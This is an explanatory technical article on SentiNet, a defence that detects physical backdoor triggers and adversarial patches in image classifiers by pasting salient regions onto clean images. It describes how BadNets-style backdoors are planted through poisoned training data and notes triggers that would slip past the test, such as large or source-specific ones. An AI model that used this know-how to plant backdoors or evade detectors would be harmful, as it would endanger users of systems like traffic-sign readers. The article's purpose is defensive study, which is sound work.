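# SentiNet: detecting physical backdoor triggers by pasting salient image regions onto clean images

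## What is a physical backdoor trigger, and what can a defender check at run time?

SentiNet is a defence for image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "stop sign" to a picture. It checks each image at run time for a small object or sticker in the scene that controls the label. The defender cuts the suspicious region out of the picture, pastes it onto other pictures known to be trustworthy, and counts how often the classifier gives them the original picture's label. Edward Chou posted the first version of *SentiNet* as a preprint in 2018, and Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino presented the method at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy workshops in 2020.

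### The classifier and the planted trigger

A classifier of this kind takes a grid of pixel values and outputs a probability for each of its classes. The class with the highest probability is the label, and that probability is the classifier's confidence. When VGG-16, a standard network of the mid-2010s with 1,000 classes, labels a photograph of a table top "banana" with 97% confidence, the other 999 classes share the remaining 3%.

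The classifiers are convolutional networks. Each layer slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, across its input. Every filter produces a feature map, which records where the filter's pattern occurs in the picture and how strongly. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into larger shapes. The maps get coarser from layer to layer but keep the rough layout of the scene, so a high value in the bottom left of a late map corresponds to something in the bottom left of the photograph. SentiNet relies on this layout because it finds the suspicious region with Grad-CAM, a method that works from the late feature maps.

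A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model. The model assigns the attacker's chosen label, the target class, to inputs that carry a chosen pattern, the trigger, and classifies other inputs normally. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network or downloads a trained one. The customer accepts the network if it is accurate enough on a private set of validation images. None of those images carries the trigger, so the check doesn't reveal the backdoor.

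Their main example is a system that finds and classifies American traffic signs, trained on 8,612 images in three classes (stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs). They tried three triggers (a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower), each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. To plant the backdoor, they added training images with the trigger and a false label. The network with the flower backdoor then classified 93.7% of stop signs with the flower as speed-limit signs. This percentage is the attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger that the network assigns to the target class.

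On clean images the same network averaged 90.2% accuracy, against 90.0% for a clean network. Its accuracy on speed-limit signs was lower, at 84.7% against 88.3%, but a customer with no clean network to compare against would have little reason to be suspicious. The flower has little effect on a clean network. In the README to a slightly different implementation of the experiment, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg report a 92.1% success rate for the flower backdoor, while a clean network classified under 1.5% of stop signs with the trigger as speed limits.

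A physical trigger is an object or sticker that someone places in the scene, rather than pixels edited in a file. The flower figures only simulate a physical trigger, because Gu and colleagues superimposed the flower on existing photographs. They also stuck an ordinary yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and a backdoored network labelled the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. One sign is weak evidence of reliability, but it shows that a physical trigger can still work when photographed.

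The flower on the stop sign became a standard test case, and *SentiNet* uses it too. The long version of *SentiNet* says the flower turns a stop sign into a *warning* sign, whereas the BadNets paper and its README give the speed limit as the target. The discrepancy does not affect how the defence works, since the paste test can be run without knowing the target class in advance.

### Poisoned networks, trojaned networks and adversarial patches

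An attacker can make a car's software misread a stop sign in quite different ways. The traffic-sign network above is a poisoned network, meaning that the backdoor entered through the training data. In a trojaned network, the attacker adds the backdoor after training by altering the weights of a clean model. Both attacks involve tampering with the model, and both let the attacker choose the trigger, such as a flower or a Post-it.

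An adversarial patch is a printed or pasted pattern that makes a model predict the attacker's class, even though nobody has tampered with the model. The attacker has to compute the pattern, because an arbitrary one, such as a flower, would have no effect. The best-known demonstration is in *Adversarial Patch* by Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017). VGG-16 classified their photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook as "banana" with 97% confidence. After they placed a printed sticker on the table, with the banana still there, VGG-16 classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

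They found the sticker's pattern by solving an optimisation problem:

p̂ = arg max over p of E[ log Pr( ŷ | A(p, x, l, t) ) ]

Here p is the patch and ŷ the target class. A pastes p onto an image x at location l after applying t, a rotation or change of scale. E is an average over random choices of image, location and transformation. The average over images matters most for SentiNet, because a pattern that scores well against only one background scores badly on average, so the optimisation favours patterns that work whatever else is in the picture.

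Brown and colleagues suspect that such patches exploit how image classification is set up. A photograph may contain several things but has only one correct label, so the network has to learn to pick out the most salient item, and they think the patch is more salient to the network than any real object. In a control that fits this explanation, they inserted a picture of a real toaster at random positions in test images, and it did much worse than the computed patches at getting the network to output "toaster". Their patch had some effect on a third-party phone app that they had not optimised it for, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the image.

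Chou and colleagues call all three attacks localized universal attacks. An attack is localized if the malicious pattern stays within one small contiguous region of the image, and universal if the attacker can reuse the same pattern on many images. The term excludes the older and better-studied kind of adversarial example, in which the attacker changes nearly every pixel of one particular image by an amount too small to see.

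Whether an attacker corrupts the training data, edits the weights or only computes an adversarial patch, the effect at run time is the same. A small region of the image determines the label, and the rest of the scene stops mattering. A defence that tests inputs for this effect does not depend on the cause. It can therefore catch adversarial patches, which a search of the network for backdoors would miss because they exploit the ordinary weaknesses of neural networks.

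An adversarial patch of this kind is universal because the attacker optimised it to be, but the universality of a backdoor trigger is an assumption about what the attacker chose to plant. The 93.7% figure for the flower covers only stop signs. Gu and colleagues give no figure for the flower on a warning sign, and their attack did not require it to work there. An attacker can also deliberately build a source-specific trigger, which works only on images from chosen original classes. A test that moves such a trigger onto other kinds of image may not detect it.

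### What the defender has to work with

Chou and colleagues assume a system that uses a pre-trained convolutional network to classify what its sensors pick up, such as a car that reads traffic signs. The attacker tries to control what the system does by placing an object in front of the camera. The attacker may know exactly how SentiNet works but cannot alter the whole image, so several conceivable ways around the defence fall outside these assumptions.

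The defender has access to the model and its gradients, and so can compute how much the score for a class would change if a given feature map changed slightly. A service that returns only a label and a confidence would not be enough for this. The defender also has the one incoming image to be checked and a set of held-out clean images (about 100 in the SentiNet experiments) to paste suspicious regions onto.

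The defender does not know what the trigger looks like, which class it targets or whether there is a trigger at all. The defender also has no access to the training data and no examples of attacks to learn from. Many other detectors of the time used a second classifier trained on known attacks, which risked missing new attacks that looked different. With SentiNet, the defender calibrates only on clean images, measuring how ordinary regions behave in the paste test and treating anything far outside that range as an attack.

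Chou and colleagues note that clean images often ship with deployed models. If the model's supplier planted the backdoor, images from that supplier are a poor basis for a test. A hundred photographs of traffic signs are not hard to gather, so the defender would do better to collect the images independently.

Two numbers measure how well any such detector works. The detection rate is the share of attack inputs that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Papers often report the true positive rate, which is the same as the detection rate, and the true negative rate, which is 100% minus the false alarm rate. For example, a detector that flags 190 of 200 images with a trigger and 50 of 1,000 clean images has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

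The detection rate and the false alarm rate have to be read together, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms in use. If a camera system processes 100,000 images of which 10 carry a trigger, the detector in this example would catch nine or ten of them and raise about 5,000 false alarms. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm, since an emergency stop is more disruptive than a second check by another sensor.

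### The idea, and the change of title

SentiNet relies on the fact that a sticker that works on almost any scene must be able to override almost any scene, which the defender can check by moving it to other images. For the stop sign with the flower, Grad-CAM produces a heatmap of the areas that supported the label "speed limit", and the flower should stand out in it. The defender cuts that area out and pastes it onto the held-out clean images. If most of them are then labeled "speed limit" too, the region is suspect, because even the decisive region of an ordinary photograph, such as the lettering on a real stop sign, usually doesn't change other images' labels if it is small. A large region can change labels merely by covering things up, so the defender repeats the test with an inert patch, such as random noise, in the same place and shape. Chou and colleagues argue that a pattern weak enough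 to pass the test is also too weak to work on most images.

The preprint was posted on 2 December 2018 with the subtitle "Detecting Physical Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems". Further versions followed on 4 December 2018 and in March and May 2020. The 2020 workshop paper has the subtitle "Detecting Localized Universal Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems". *SentiNet* (2018) lists data poisoning, trojaned networks and "adversarial examples" in its summary as attacks it detects. The later summary replaces "adversarial examples" with "adversarial patches".

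The second title is more accurate because the paste test needs an attack to be localized and universal, whether or not it involves a real object. Many physical attacks lack one of these properties, so the test can't be expected to catch them. Brown and colleagues mention a 3D-printed turtle whose whole surface carries subtle changes that make a network classify it as a rifle, and a pair of glasses that fools face recognition but was designed for one wearer's face. The turtle's changes aren't confined to a small region that could be cut out and moved, and there is no reason to expect the glasses to work on anyone else. The test does apply, without modification, to a patch that someone pastes into an image file, even though that patch isn't physical.

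The seven-page workshop paper concentrates on adversarial patches and refers readers to the extended version for the results on poisoned and trojaned networks. Nearly all of the original evidence about backdoors, including the flower example, is therefore in the extended version.

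## How does SentiNet find the part of the image to test?

SentiNet cuts out whichever region contributed most to the label, regardless of whether it looks like a sticker. Every classified image has such a region, including images no attacker has altered. In a clean photograph of a dog, it might be the dog's face. This first stage therefore can't distinguish an attack from an ordinary picture, and only supplies the regions for the paste test.

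A heatmap for the predicted label often covers ordinary objects in the scene as well as the trigger. SentiNet therefore identifies what other classes the image contains and removes the areas that support them from the heatmap.

### Class proposals

The backdoored network labels the stop sign with the flower "speed limit", but the lettering and the octagonal outline are still in the picture, so a crop that leaves out the flower should get the correct label. Because the attack occupies only a small region, Chou and colleagues hope to recover the true class by running the model on pieces of the image that contain no part of the attack.

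SentiNet picks out pieces of the image with selective search, an algorithm from object detection. It groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour and texture into small regions, merges these step by step into larger ones, and lists the regions from every stage. The list is long and the regions overlap, so at least one probably contains most of the real object and none of the trigger. Sliding a window across the image, or using a network trained to propose regions, would also work.

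The model then classifies every piece as a separate image. SentiNet drops the pieces that get the same label as the whole image and keeps the k most confident of the remaining predictions. In an invented example, a photograph of a beagle on a sofa carries an adversarial patch, and the model labels the whole image "toaster". The model also labels the piece with the patch "toaster", so SentiNet drops it. The dog's head gets "beagle" with 91% confidence, part of the sofa gets "studio couch" with 64%, and a piece of carpet gets "doormat" with 22%. With k = 2, the proposed classes are "beagle" and "studio couch".

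*SentiNet* recommends setting k slightly above the number of classes in a typical image from the dataset. ImageNet, the collection of photographs used to train VGG-16, has about 1.5 classes per image, so k = 2. A much larger k would probably do harm, because a classifier has to give every piece some label, even a piece of bare carpet, and the extra places would go to these accidental labels.

The step adds little when the classifier has few classes. The traffic-sign network has three, so only two remain once the predicted class is excluded, and k = 2 would normally select both.

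The published algorithm also has a small gap. It ranks pairs of a class and a confidence but doesn't stop one class from taking both places, so two overlapping crops of the beagle's head could exclude the sofa. Keeping only the best score for each class before ranking would prevent this.

### From a class to a heatmap

SentiNet next uses Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), to find where in the image the evidence for a given class lies. Grad-CAM works on a trained network without altering or retraining it, so a defender can check the network that is actually running. Its predecessor, CAM, required a particular arrangement of final layers, so many networks had to be rebuilt and retrained before it could be used.

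Grad-CAM also takes little computation, since it needs only one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues compared its heatmaps with those from a slower technique, which covers up parts of the image one at a time and records how far the class score falls. The heatmaps were very similar, but Grad-CAM took orders of magnitude less computation.

SentiNet depends even more on the heatmap changing with the class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM's heatmap covers the cat for the cat class and the dog for the dog class. Some earlier gradient methods produced finer detail but nearly identical pictures for both animals. With those methods, subtracting one class's region from another's would leave almost nothing.

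The calculation starts from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, because the fully connected layers after it lose the layout of the scene. Write A(m, i, j) for the value of feature map m in row i and column j, and s for the network's score for the class in question. This is the raw score, before the softmax, the final operation that turns all the scores into probabilities. The gradient ∂s/∂A(m, i, j) measures how fast the score rises when that one value rises slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the Z cells of a map to get a single weight for the whole map:

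α(m) = (1/Z) · Σ over i, j of ∂s / ∂A(m, i, j)

A positive weight means that the feature counts as evidence for the class, and a negative weight means that it counts against it. Grad-CAM then multiplies every map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and replaces negative totals with zero:

L(i, j) = ReLU( Σ over m of α(m) · A(m, i, j) ), where ReLU(x) = max(x, 0)

Selvaraju and colleagues apply the ReLU to keep only the areas that raise the score, since areas with negative totals probably belong to other classes. Without it, the heatmaps sometimes covered more than the target class, and localization got worse.

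As an invented example, a network has two feature maps of 2×2 cells. The image is the stop sign with the flower at the bottom right, and the class is "speed limit". Map A1 responds to petals and A2 to the lettering along the top. The gradients for A1 are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which average to a weight of 0.5. Those for A2 are −0.4, −0.2, −0.2 and 0, which average to −0.2, so lettering lowers the score for "speed limit".

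| Cell | A1 | A2 | 0.5 × A1 − 0.2 × A2 | After the ReLU | In the mask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | No |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | −0.4 | 0 | No |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Bottom right | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Yes |

The last column comes from thresholding the heatmap into a mask, which marks each cell as in or out. SentiNet keeps the cells that reach 15% of the highest value. The highest value here is 2, so the threshold is 0.3 and only the bottom right cell, which contains the flower, stays in.

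Because the threshold is relative to the heatmap's peak, the mask's size depends on how much one spot dominates. If A1 had the value 1 in the bottom right cell, the heatmap would peak at 0.5 and the threshold would fall to 0.075. The top left cell, still at 0.1, would then join the mask. Masks tend to be small and tight when a trigger dominates the prediction, and larger when the evidence in an ordinary image is spread over a large object.

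Selvaraju and colleagues used the same 15% threshold when they tested how well Grad-CAM finds objects. They drew a box around the largest connected piece of the thresholded heatmap and compared it with the box that human annotators had drawn. With VGG-16, the result was wrong for 56.5% of ImageNet validation images. This includes the 30.4% of images that the network misclassified, which count as errors wherever the box is. Among correctly classified images, the box was therefore wrong more than a third of the time.

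That test is stricter than SentiNet requires, because a box around a dog's head fails if the annotators boxed the whole dog, even though the head may be what drove the label. SentiNet only needs the part that influenced the label, and for a trigger that part is more likely to be the whole object. The figure is still a reason not to treat the mask as a precise outline.

### Removing the other classes from the mask

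SentiNet runs Grad-CAM on the whole image, once for the predicted class and once for each proposed class, even though the proposed classes came from crops. In the beagle photograph, the model may assign "beagle" a tiny probability when the patch is in view, but Grad-CAM can still produce a heatmap from the gradients of the raw beagle score. Using probabilities would be messier because the softmax makes each class's probability depend on every other class's score.

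The defender then takes the predicted class's mask and deletes every cell it shares with any proposed class's mask. *SentiNet* illustrates this with a face that carries a trigger. The mask for the predicted person covers the trigger and some of the face, presumably because eyes and a mouth slightly raise the score of almost anyone the network can recognise. The masks for the proposed people lie on the face, so subtracting them leaves the trigger.

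Suppose the predicted person's mask has nine cells, four on the trigger and five on the face. A proposed person's mask has eight cells, all on the face, including those five. Subtracting the second mask from the first leaves the four trigger cells. The other three face cells in the second mask have no effect because they aren't in the first.

A reduced mask is never larger than the original. This helps in the paste test because a smaller region covers less of each clean image.

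Subtraction can also delete the trigger that SentiNet is trying to isolate. A crop might contain one corner of the trigger and get an odd label with high confidence, and the heatmap for that label could then cover the trigger itself. To prevent this, the algorithm passes on the original mask along with the reduced ones, which makes three masks per image when k = 2.

*SentiNet*'s published algorithm removes only one proposed class to make each reduced mask. If the "toaster" mask in the beagle photograph spilled over onto both the dog and the sofa, one reduced mask would still include some sofa and the other some dog, so neither would isolate the patch. Removing both classes at once would isolate it, at a greater risk of cutting into the patch, but the algorithm doesn't do this.

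On clean images, the subtraction often leaves little of the region. ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog, so the classifier might easily label a crop of a beagle's head as another kind of hound. The heatmap for that breed would cover much of the same face, and subtracting it would leave almost nothing. This is harmless, because a nearly empty region changes hardly any labels when the defender pastes it onto other images.

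*SentiNet* does not explain how to combine the results from several masks. The paste-test algorithm accepts a set of masks but returns a single fooled count, the number of clean images that take on the suspicious label. If the defender pastes each of three regions onto each of 100 images, the algorithm has no rule for combining the 300 results into one verdict. The mask-generating step gives each reduced mask a confidence that could have served as a weight, but the testing algorithm does not use it.

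The rule for combining the results from an image's regions affects the error rates. Suppose the paste test wrongly flags 5% of regions from clean images. If the defender raises an alarm when any of an image's three regions is flagged, the false alarm rate is between 5%, when the same images are flagged on all three regions, and 15%, when no image is flagged on more than one. Requiring all three regions to be flagged would reduce false alarms, but then a single bad subtraction that deleted the trigger would let an attack through. Raising an alarm on any flagged region seems closer to the purpose of keeping several masks, and the defender can limit false alarms by calibrating on clean images with the same rule. Two faithful implementations of the paper could use different rules, in which case their detection rates would not be strictly comparable.

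### How coarse the mask is

The mask cannot be finer than the feature maps it is computed from. VGG-16 takes 224×224-pixel images, and its last convolutional layer produces 14×14 maps, so each cell stands for a square 16 pixels wide. *SentiNet* describes taking the maps from the final pooling layer, which in VGG-16 shrinks them to 7×7, with cells 32 pixels wide. Interpolating the heatmap up to the image's size smooths its edges but adds no information about where the trigger ends. Each value in a late map also depends on an area of the image well beyond its own square, which blurs the position further.

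We can calculate the effect on a small trigger, such as a square sticker one eighth as wide as the image, by assuming that the mask consists of every cell the sticker touches. The sticker fills 1.6% of the image.

| Feature maps | One cell, as a share of the image | Mask if the sticker lines up well with the cells | Mask if it lines up badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14×14 | 0.5% | 2.0% (4 cells) | 4.6% (9 cells) |
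| 7×7 | 2.0% | 2.0% (1 cell) | 8.2% (4 cells) |
| 4×4 | 6.3% | 6.3% (1 cell) | 25% (4 cells) |

The cut-out region is at worst about three times the size of the sticker with 14×14 maps, but with 4×4 maps it can be a quarter of the picture, nearly all of it background. A region that large changes many labels just by covering up parts of the images it is pasted onto. If thresholding instead drops some of the cells that the sticker touches, the region contains only part of the trigger, which may not work on other images.

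Earlier layers have finer maps, so using one would give SentiNet sharper masks, but SentiNet would also lose some of the difference between classes that the subtraction depends on. In ResNets, a family of much deeper networks, Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM became markedly worse at telling classes apart as they moved from deep layers to shallow ones.

Coarse heatmaps caused trouble in the original road-sign experiment, and they later made localization unworkable for Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021). In *SLAP*, they attacked traffic-sign classifiers by projecting patterns of light onto stop signs, and they wanted to test whether SentiNet would detect the projections. Their two classifiers take images of only 32×32 pixels and end in 4×4 feature maps, so Grad-CAM produced blocky regions. They could not identify the salient area accurately from these regions and called the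 masks unusable.

Lovisotto and colleagues replaced Grad-CAM with XRAI, a newer method that builds up salient regions gradually at the image's full resolution. The swap was reasonable, and it shows that the paste test does not depend on any particular way of finding the region. But it also means they tested a modified SentiNet, so their results are evidence about the paste test and much less about the localization stage that Chou and colleagues designed.

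### Grad-CAM or Grad-CAM++?

Published descriptions disagree about which heatmap method SentiNet uses. Lovisotto and colleagues name Grad-CAM++ in their appendix but write "GradCam" in their main text, with a citation to the Grad-CAM++ paper. The confusion probably goes back to *SentiNet* itself, which has two citations for Grad-CAM, one to the Grad-CAM++ paper and one to the original Grad-CAM paper.

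The method as published uses Grad-CAM, not Grad-CAM++. *SentiNet* gives a formula that takes the plain average of the gradients and applies the ReLU to the weighted sum, as Grad-CAM does. The final version of the preprint mentions Grad-CAM++ only as a possible future improvement, which would make no sense if the system already used it. The text does say that the ReLU keeps only the positive gradient signals, which is a feature of Grad-CAM++, but in the printed formula the ReLU acts on the weighted sum, after positive and negative gradients have been averaged together.

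Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, changed how each feature map gets its weight:

w(m) = Σ over i, j of a(m, i, j) · ReLU( ∂Y / ∂A(m, i, j) )

Each cell now has its own coefficient a(m, i, j), calculated from second and third derivatives, and negative gradients are removed before summing. Y is the exponential of the raw class score, which makes the higher derivatives easy to compute. If every coefficient equals 1/Z and no gradient is negative, the formula reduces to Grad-CAM's plain average.

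The difference can change SentiNet's mask. If every coefficient in the 2×2 example is 1/4 and the score stays the same, only the treatment of negative gradients differs. The petal map A1 keeps its weight of 0.5. The lettering map A2 has no positive gradients, so its weight rises from −0.2 to 0. This raises the top left cell from 0.1 to 0.5, above the threshold of 0.3, so the mask grows from one cell to two and includes part of the sign's lettering as well as the flower.

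Grad-CAM++ can also preserve small features that Grad-CAM loses, which could matter for triggers. Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out that plain averaging gives more weight to features that cover a large area. In their illustration, three feature maps of 80 cells each respond to different parts of the evidence for one class, in 15, 4 and 2 cells. Every responding cell has a value and a gradient of 1, and all other cells have 0. Grad-CAM gives the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest part is faint in the heatmap. If the parts don't overlap, SentiNet's threshold is 15% of 15/80, or 2.25/80, so the two-cell part falls just below it and is left out of the mask. Grad-CAM++ gives all three maps a weight of 1, so the mask includes all three parts.

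Plain Grad-CAM could miss part of a trigger in this way if the trigger's parts activate different filters, as the petals and centre of a flower might. The illustration assumes that every part has the same gradient, though. A small part that strongly affects the label would have a larger gradient, so Grad-CAM might well keep it. With Grad-CAM++, SentiNet's masks would probably capture more of the trigger but also be larger and include more background. They would not be any sharper, because Grad-CAM++ uses the same coarse feature maps.

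## How does pasting that part onto clean images expose a trigger?

The paste test gives two numbers for each region that SentiNet cuts out, one with the region itself and one with an inert patch in its place. SentiNet then compares this pair with the pairs from clean images.

### The fooled count and the inert patch

SentiNet multiplies the incoming image by the mask to keep the pixels inside the region and blank out the rest. It lays the remaining pixels over each clean image, and the model classifies the result. Suppose the model labelled the incoming image "toaster". If it gives 97 of the 100 altered clean images the same label, the fooled count is 97 and the fooled rate is 97%.

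Chou and colleagues describe no step that moves or resizes the region, so a sticker in the bottom right corner of the incoming image is apparently pasted into the same corner of every clean image. Keeping the position suits triggers that work only in one place. The trigger in their face-recognition experiment was designed for a fixed part of the picture, so they put it in the bottom right corner of every face. Some other run-time detectors blend the whole incoming image with clean ones, so they don't need to find the region, but blending also fades the trigger.

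A large harmless object can also have a high fooled count, so SentiNet uses the inert patch to measure how much a region of that size disrupts the model just by covering things up. It fills the same mask with a pattern that means nothing to the model and lays that over the same clean images. The model classifies them again, and SentiNet records its confidence in whichever class comes out on top. The mean over all the clean images is the average confidence, or AvgConf. For n clean images and an incoming image with label y, the two measurements are:

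Fooled = number of clean images i for which label(image i with the region) = y

AvgConf = (1/n) · Σ over i of confidence(image i with the inert patch)

A high AvgConf means that the model stays confident despite a patch of this size and position, presumably because the main object is still visible. When AvgConf is low, the patch's shape alone is enough to reduce the model's confidence, so a high fooled count is weak evidence about what the region contains.

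SentiNet switches from counting labels to averaging confidence for the inert test because random noise almost never makes a model label an image "sheepdog", however much of the picture it covers. A count of "sheepdog" labels would be near zero for large and small patches alike, so it wouldn't show the effect of covering part of the image.

The default inert patch is random noise. Chou and colleagues also tried a checkerboard in the face-recognition experiment, after observing that the network responds only weakly to it, and the detection rate was 99.2% with both patterns. Lovisotto and colleagues compared the same two patterns on their traffic-sign classifiers and also found no significant difference. The choice of pattern doesn't seem to matter much, as long as the model responds only weakly to it.

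With 100 clean images, SentiNet needs 200 classifications for each region, so an image with three masks needs 600. The defender can't run the inert-patch classifications in advance, because the inert patch has to match a mask that SentiNet computes only when the image arrives.

### Three regions on one plot

In an invented example, a classifier with 1,000 everyday classes has a backdoor that makes a small star-shaped sticker produce the label "toaster". The classifier receives three photographs: a park bench with the sticker on it, which it labels "toaster"; a street with a small clock on a distant wall, which it labels "analog clock"; and a close-up of a sheepdog whose head fills more than half the frame. SentiNet cuts out the sticker, the clock face and the dog's head and tests each by pasting it onto the same 100 clean images.

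| Region | Size | Fooled count | AvgConf | Position on the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker (trigger) | Small | 97 | 0.93 | Top right |
| Clock face (harmless detail) | Small | 3 | 0.93 | Bottom right |
| Sheepdog's head (harmless object) | Large | 70 | 0.35 | Top left |

The plot has AvgConf on the horizontal axis and the fooled count on the vertical axis. The sticker and the clock face have the same AvgConf because they are about the same size and cover nothing important, so only the fooled count separates them. The model still classifies a photograph of a canoe as a canoe when a small clock is pasted in the corner, but it classifies nearly every image with the sticker as a toaster.

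The sheepdog's fooled count is much closer to the sticker's, and a detector that flagged every region with a fooled count above 50 would flag both. "Fooled" is a slightly unfair word here, because the model is right to label a picture that is mostly a sheepdog's head as a sheepdog. AvgConf shows that the head is a large object. With noise in place of the head, the model's mean confidence drops to 0.35, so the head was covering most of what the model uses to classify the clean images.

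A region in the bottom left corner of the plot would be large but have little effect of its own, such as a wide stretch of sky. It covers up the clean images without making them look like anything in particular, so the model assigns them to many different classes and few of the labels match.

Chou and colleagues noticed that attacking images cluster near the top right of the plot. They attribute this to the attacker designing the pattern to change the label of many images without blocking much of the scene. Changing many labels is close to a definition of a universal attack. The pattern blocks little of the scene because stickers are usually small, but an attacker doesn't need the rest of the scene to stay visible. A large trigger that fools every image would land at the top left, among the sheepdog images. A source-specific trigger would land too low, because it would fool only the clean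 images from the classes it works on.

A coarse mask also shifts a trigger closer to the harmless regions on the plot. An oversized mask enlarges the inert patch as well, which lowers AvgConf and moves the point left. A mask that cuts off part of the sticker may lower the fooled count.

The fooled count also depends on which clean images the defender picks. A region that fools the model on 70% of all possible images will fool it on 70 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.6, so another 100 images might well have given 65 or 75. With 20 clean images, the standard deviation would be about 10 percentage points. This variation hardly matters for the sticker, which has 94 more fooled images than the clock face, but it could change the result for regions near the boundary.

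### What the published algorithm counts

Chou and colleagues' pseudocode for the paste test, Algorithm 3, doesn't quite match their prose. The prose describes how often the region "results in a misclassification", and the workshop version of *SentiNet* refers to a "change in classification". Suppose SentiNet pastes the sheepdog's head onto a clean image of a canoe, and the model labels the result "bathtub". Both phrases would include this case, but the pseudocode in both versions excludes it, because it counts only pasted images whose new label matches the label of the incoming image.

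If pasting the sheepdog's head made the model label 70 images as sheepdogs and 22 others as various wrong classes, the fooled count would be 70 by the pseudocode and 92 by the prose. The stricter count is better because an attack is meant to produce one particular label, while covering part of an image produces all kinds of wrong labels. Requiring the label to match therefore already removes some of the covering effect. Lovisotto and colleagues also read the method this way and defined the fooled percentage as the share of images that the model assigns to the suspected class.

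Unlike the prose definition, matching the label counts a clean image that already belonged to the suspect class as fooled, even if the pasted region does nothing. This rarely matters with 1,000 classes and 100 clean images, because each class has an average of only 0.1 images in the sample. But for the traffic-sign network, which has three classes, Chou and colleagues selected the clean images from each class with equal probability, so about 33 of 100 would already have any given label. If SentiNet cut a patch of bare metal from a stop sign and pasted it where it changed no predictions, the fooled count would still be about 33.

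An even offset of 33 compresses the scale but affects every class equally. With an uneven set of clean images, a harmless region can outscore a trigger. Suppose the set has 60 stop signs, 20 speed-limit signs and 20 warning signs. A patch of bare metal from a stop sign then scores 60 without changing any predictions, while a trigger that targets "warning" and converts 35 of the other 80 images scores only 55. The defender can fix this by leaving out the clean images that the model already assigns to the suspect class and dividing by the number that remain. The bare metal would then score 0 out of 40, and the trigger 35 out of 80, or 44%. The published algorithm doesn't include this correction.

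The pseudocode also obtains the model's confidence on the images with the real region, but never uses it. A clean image that the model now labels "toaster" with 25% confidence, narrowly ahead of several other classes, counts as much as one it labels "toaster" with 99%. Averaging the confidence in the suspect class would distinguish a trigger that makes the model highly confident from an object that barely makes that class the top label. Counting labels is simpler, and it matches what an attacker wants, since a system that acts on the top label will act on it in both cases.

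AvgConf is the model's average confidence in whatever it predicts, right or wrong. Covering part of an image usually lowers that confidence, but some models may classify a large block of noise as a jigsaw puzzle with high confidence. If a model labelled every clean image "jigsaw puzzle" with 90% confidence once the inert patch covered half of it, AvgConf would be 0.90 even though the model could no longer recognise anything. The sheepdog would then move from the top left of the plot to the top right and cause a false alarm.

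A more direct measurement would be the share of clean images that keep their original label under the inert patch. In the jigsaw case that share would be close to zero, showing that the patch hides the objects. This measurement needs only the model's predictions before and after pasting, not human labels. The defender can also check in advance whether a pattern is suitable by pasting large patches of it onto clean images and seeing whether one label keeps coming up.

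The number of classes also limits how low AvgConf can go. The probabilities add up to 1, so with three classes the top one always has at least one third, and the horizontal axis runs from 0.33 to 1. An AvgConf of 0.35 would mean that a network with three classes is almost completely uncertain, but for a network with 1,000 classes it would still mean a strong preference. Values from different models therefore aren't comparable, and a boundary drawn for one model can't be applied to another.

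Algorithm 3 doesn't work as written when an image has several masks. It pastes every region onto every clean image, adds up the confidences, and divides the total by the number of clean images alone. With three regions and 100 clean images, it would divide the sum of 300 confidences by 100, so AvgConf could reach 3. The algorithm makes sense only if the defender runs it separately for each region, which gives three points on the plot for this one image.

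### Drawing the boundary from clean images

Chou and colleagues considered fixed thresholds for the two measurements but rejected them because they saw no good way to choose the thresholds or to decide which measurement matters more. In the example, a fooled count of 60 is unremarkable for a region with an AvgConf of 0.35 but very suspicious for one with an AvgConf of 0.93, so the limit on the count has to fall as AvgConf rises.

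In the paper's plot for the trojaned face-recognition network, a parabola easily separates the attacking images from the clean ones. A standard learning method, such as a support vector machine, could find such a boundary, but it would need labelled examples of attacks. SentiNet instead draws the boundary along the upper edge of the clean points.

The defender gets a point for a clean image by testing it like an incoming image. SentiNet finds the region behind its label, pastes that region onto the held-out images, repeats the test with the inert patch, and records the fooled count and AvgConf. The defender then divides the AvgConf axis into intervals, takes the clean point with the highest fooled count in each, and fits a curve to these points by non-linear least squares, adjusting the curve's parameters to minimize the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the curve and the points.

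Eight invented clean images are enough to continue the example. Each entry in the table gives AvgConf first and then the fooled count.

| AvgConf interval | Highest clean point | Other clean point | Fitted curve at the highest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.30, 81 | 0.35, 60 | 82 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.50, 53 | 0.45, 30 | 50 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.70, 23 | 0.75, 9 | 26 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.90, 11 | 0.95, 2 | 10 |

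The best-fitting parabola through the four highest points is

f(a) = 100a² − 240a + 145

where a is AvgConf and f(a) is the fooled count at the boundary. For the sticker, a is 0.93 and the boundary is at about 8, so its fooled count of 97 is far above. The clock face has the same AvgConf and a count of 3, which is below. For the sheepdog's head, a is 0.35 and the boundary is at about 73. Its count of 70 is just below, so SentiNet lets the photograph through.

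Chou and colleagues don't specify the formula for the curve or the width of the intervals. Both choices matter most where clean points are scarce. Wide intervals give few points to fit, and narrow ones may contain only one image each. A lone image's point counts as the highest in its interval, even though it may lie well below a typical upper edge.

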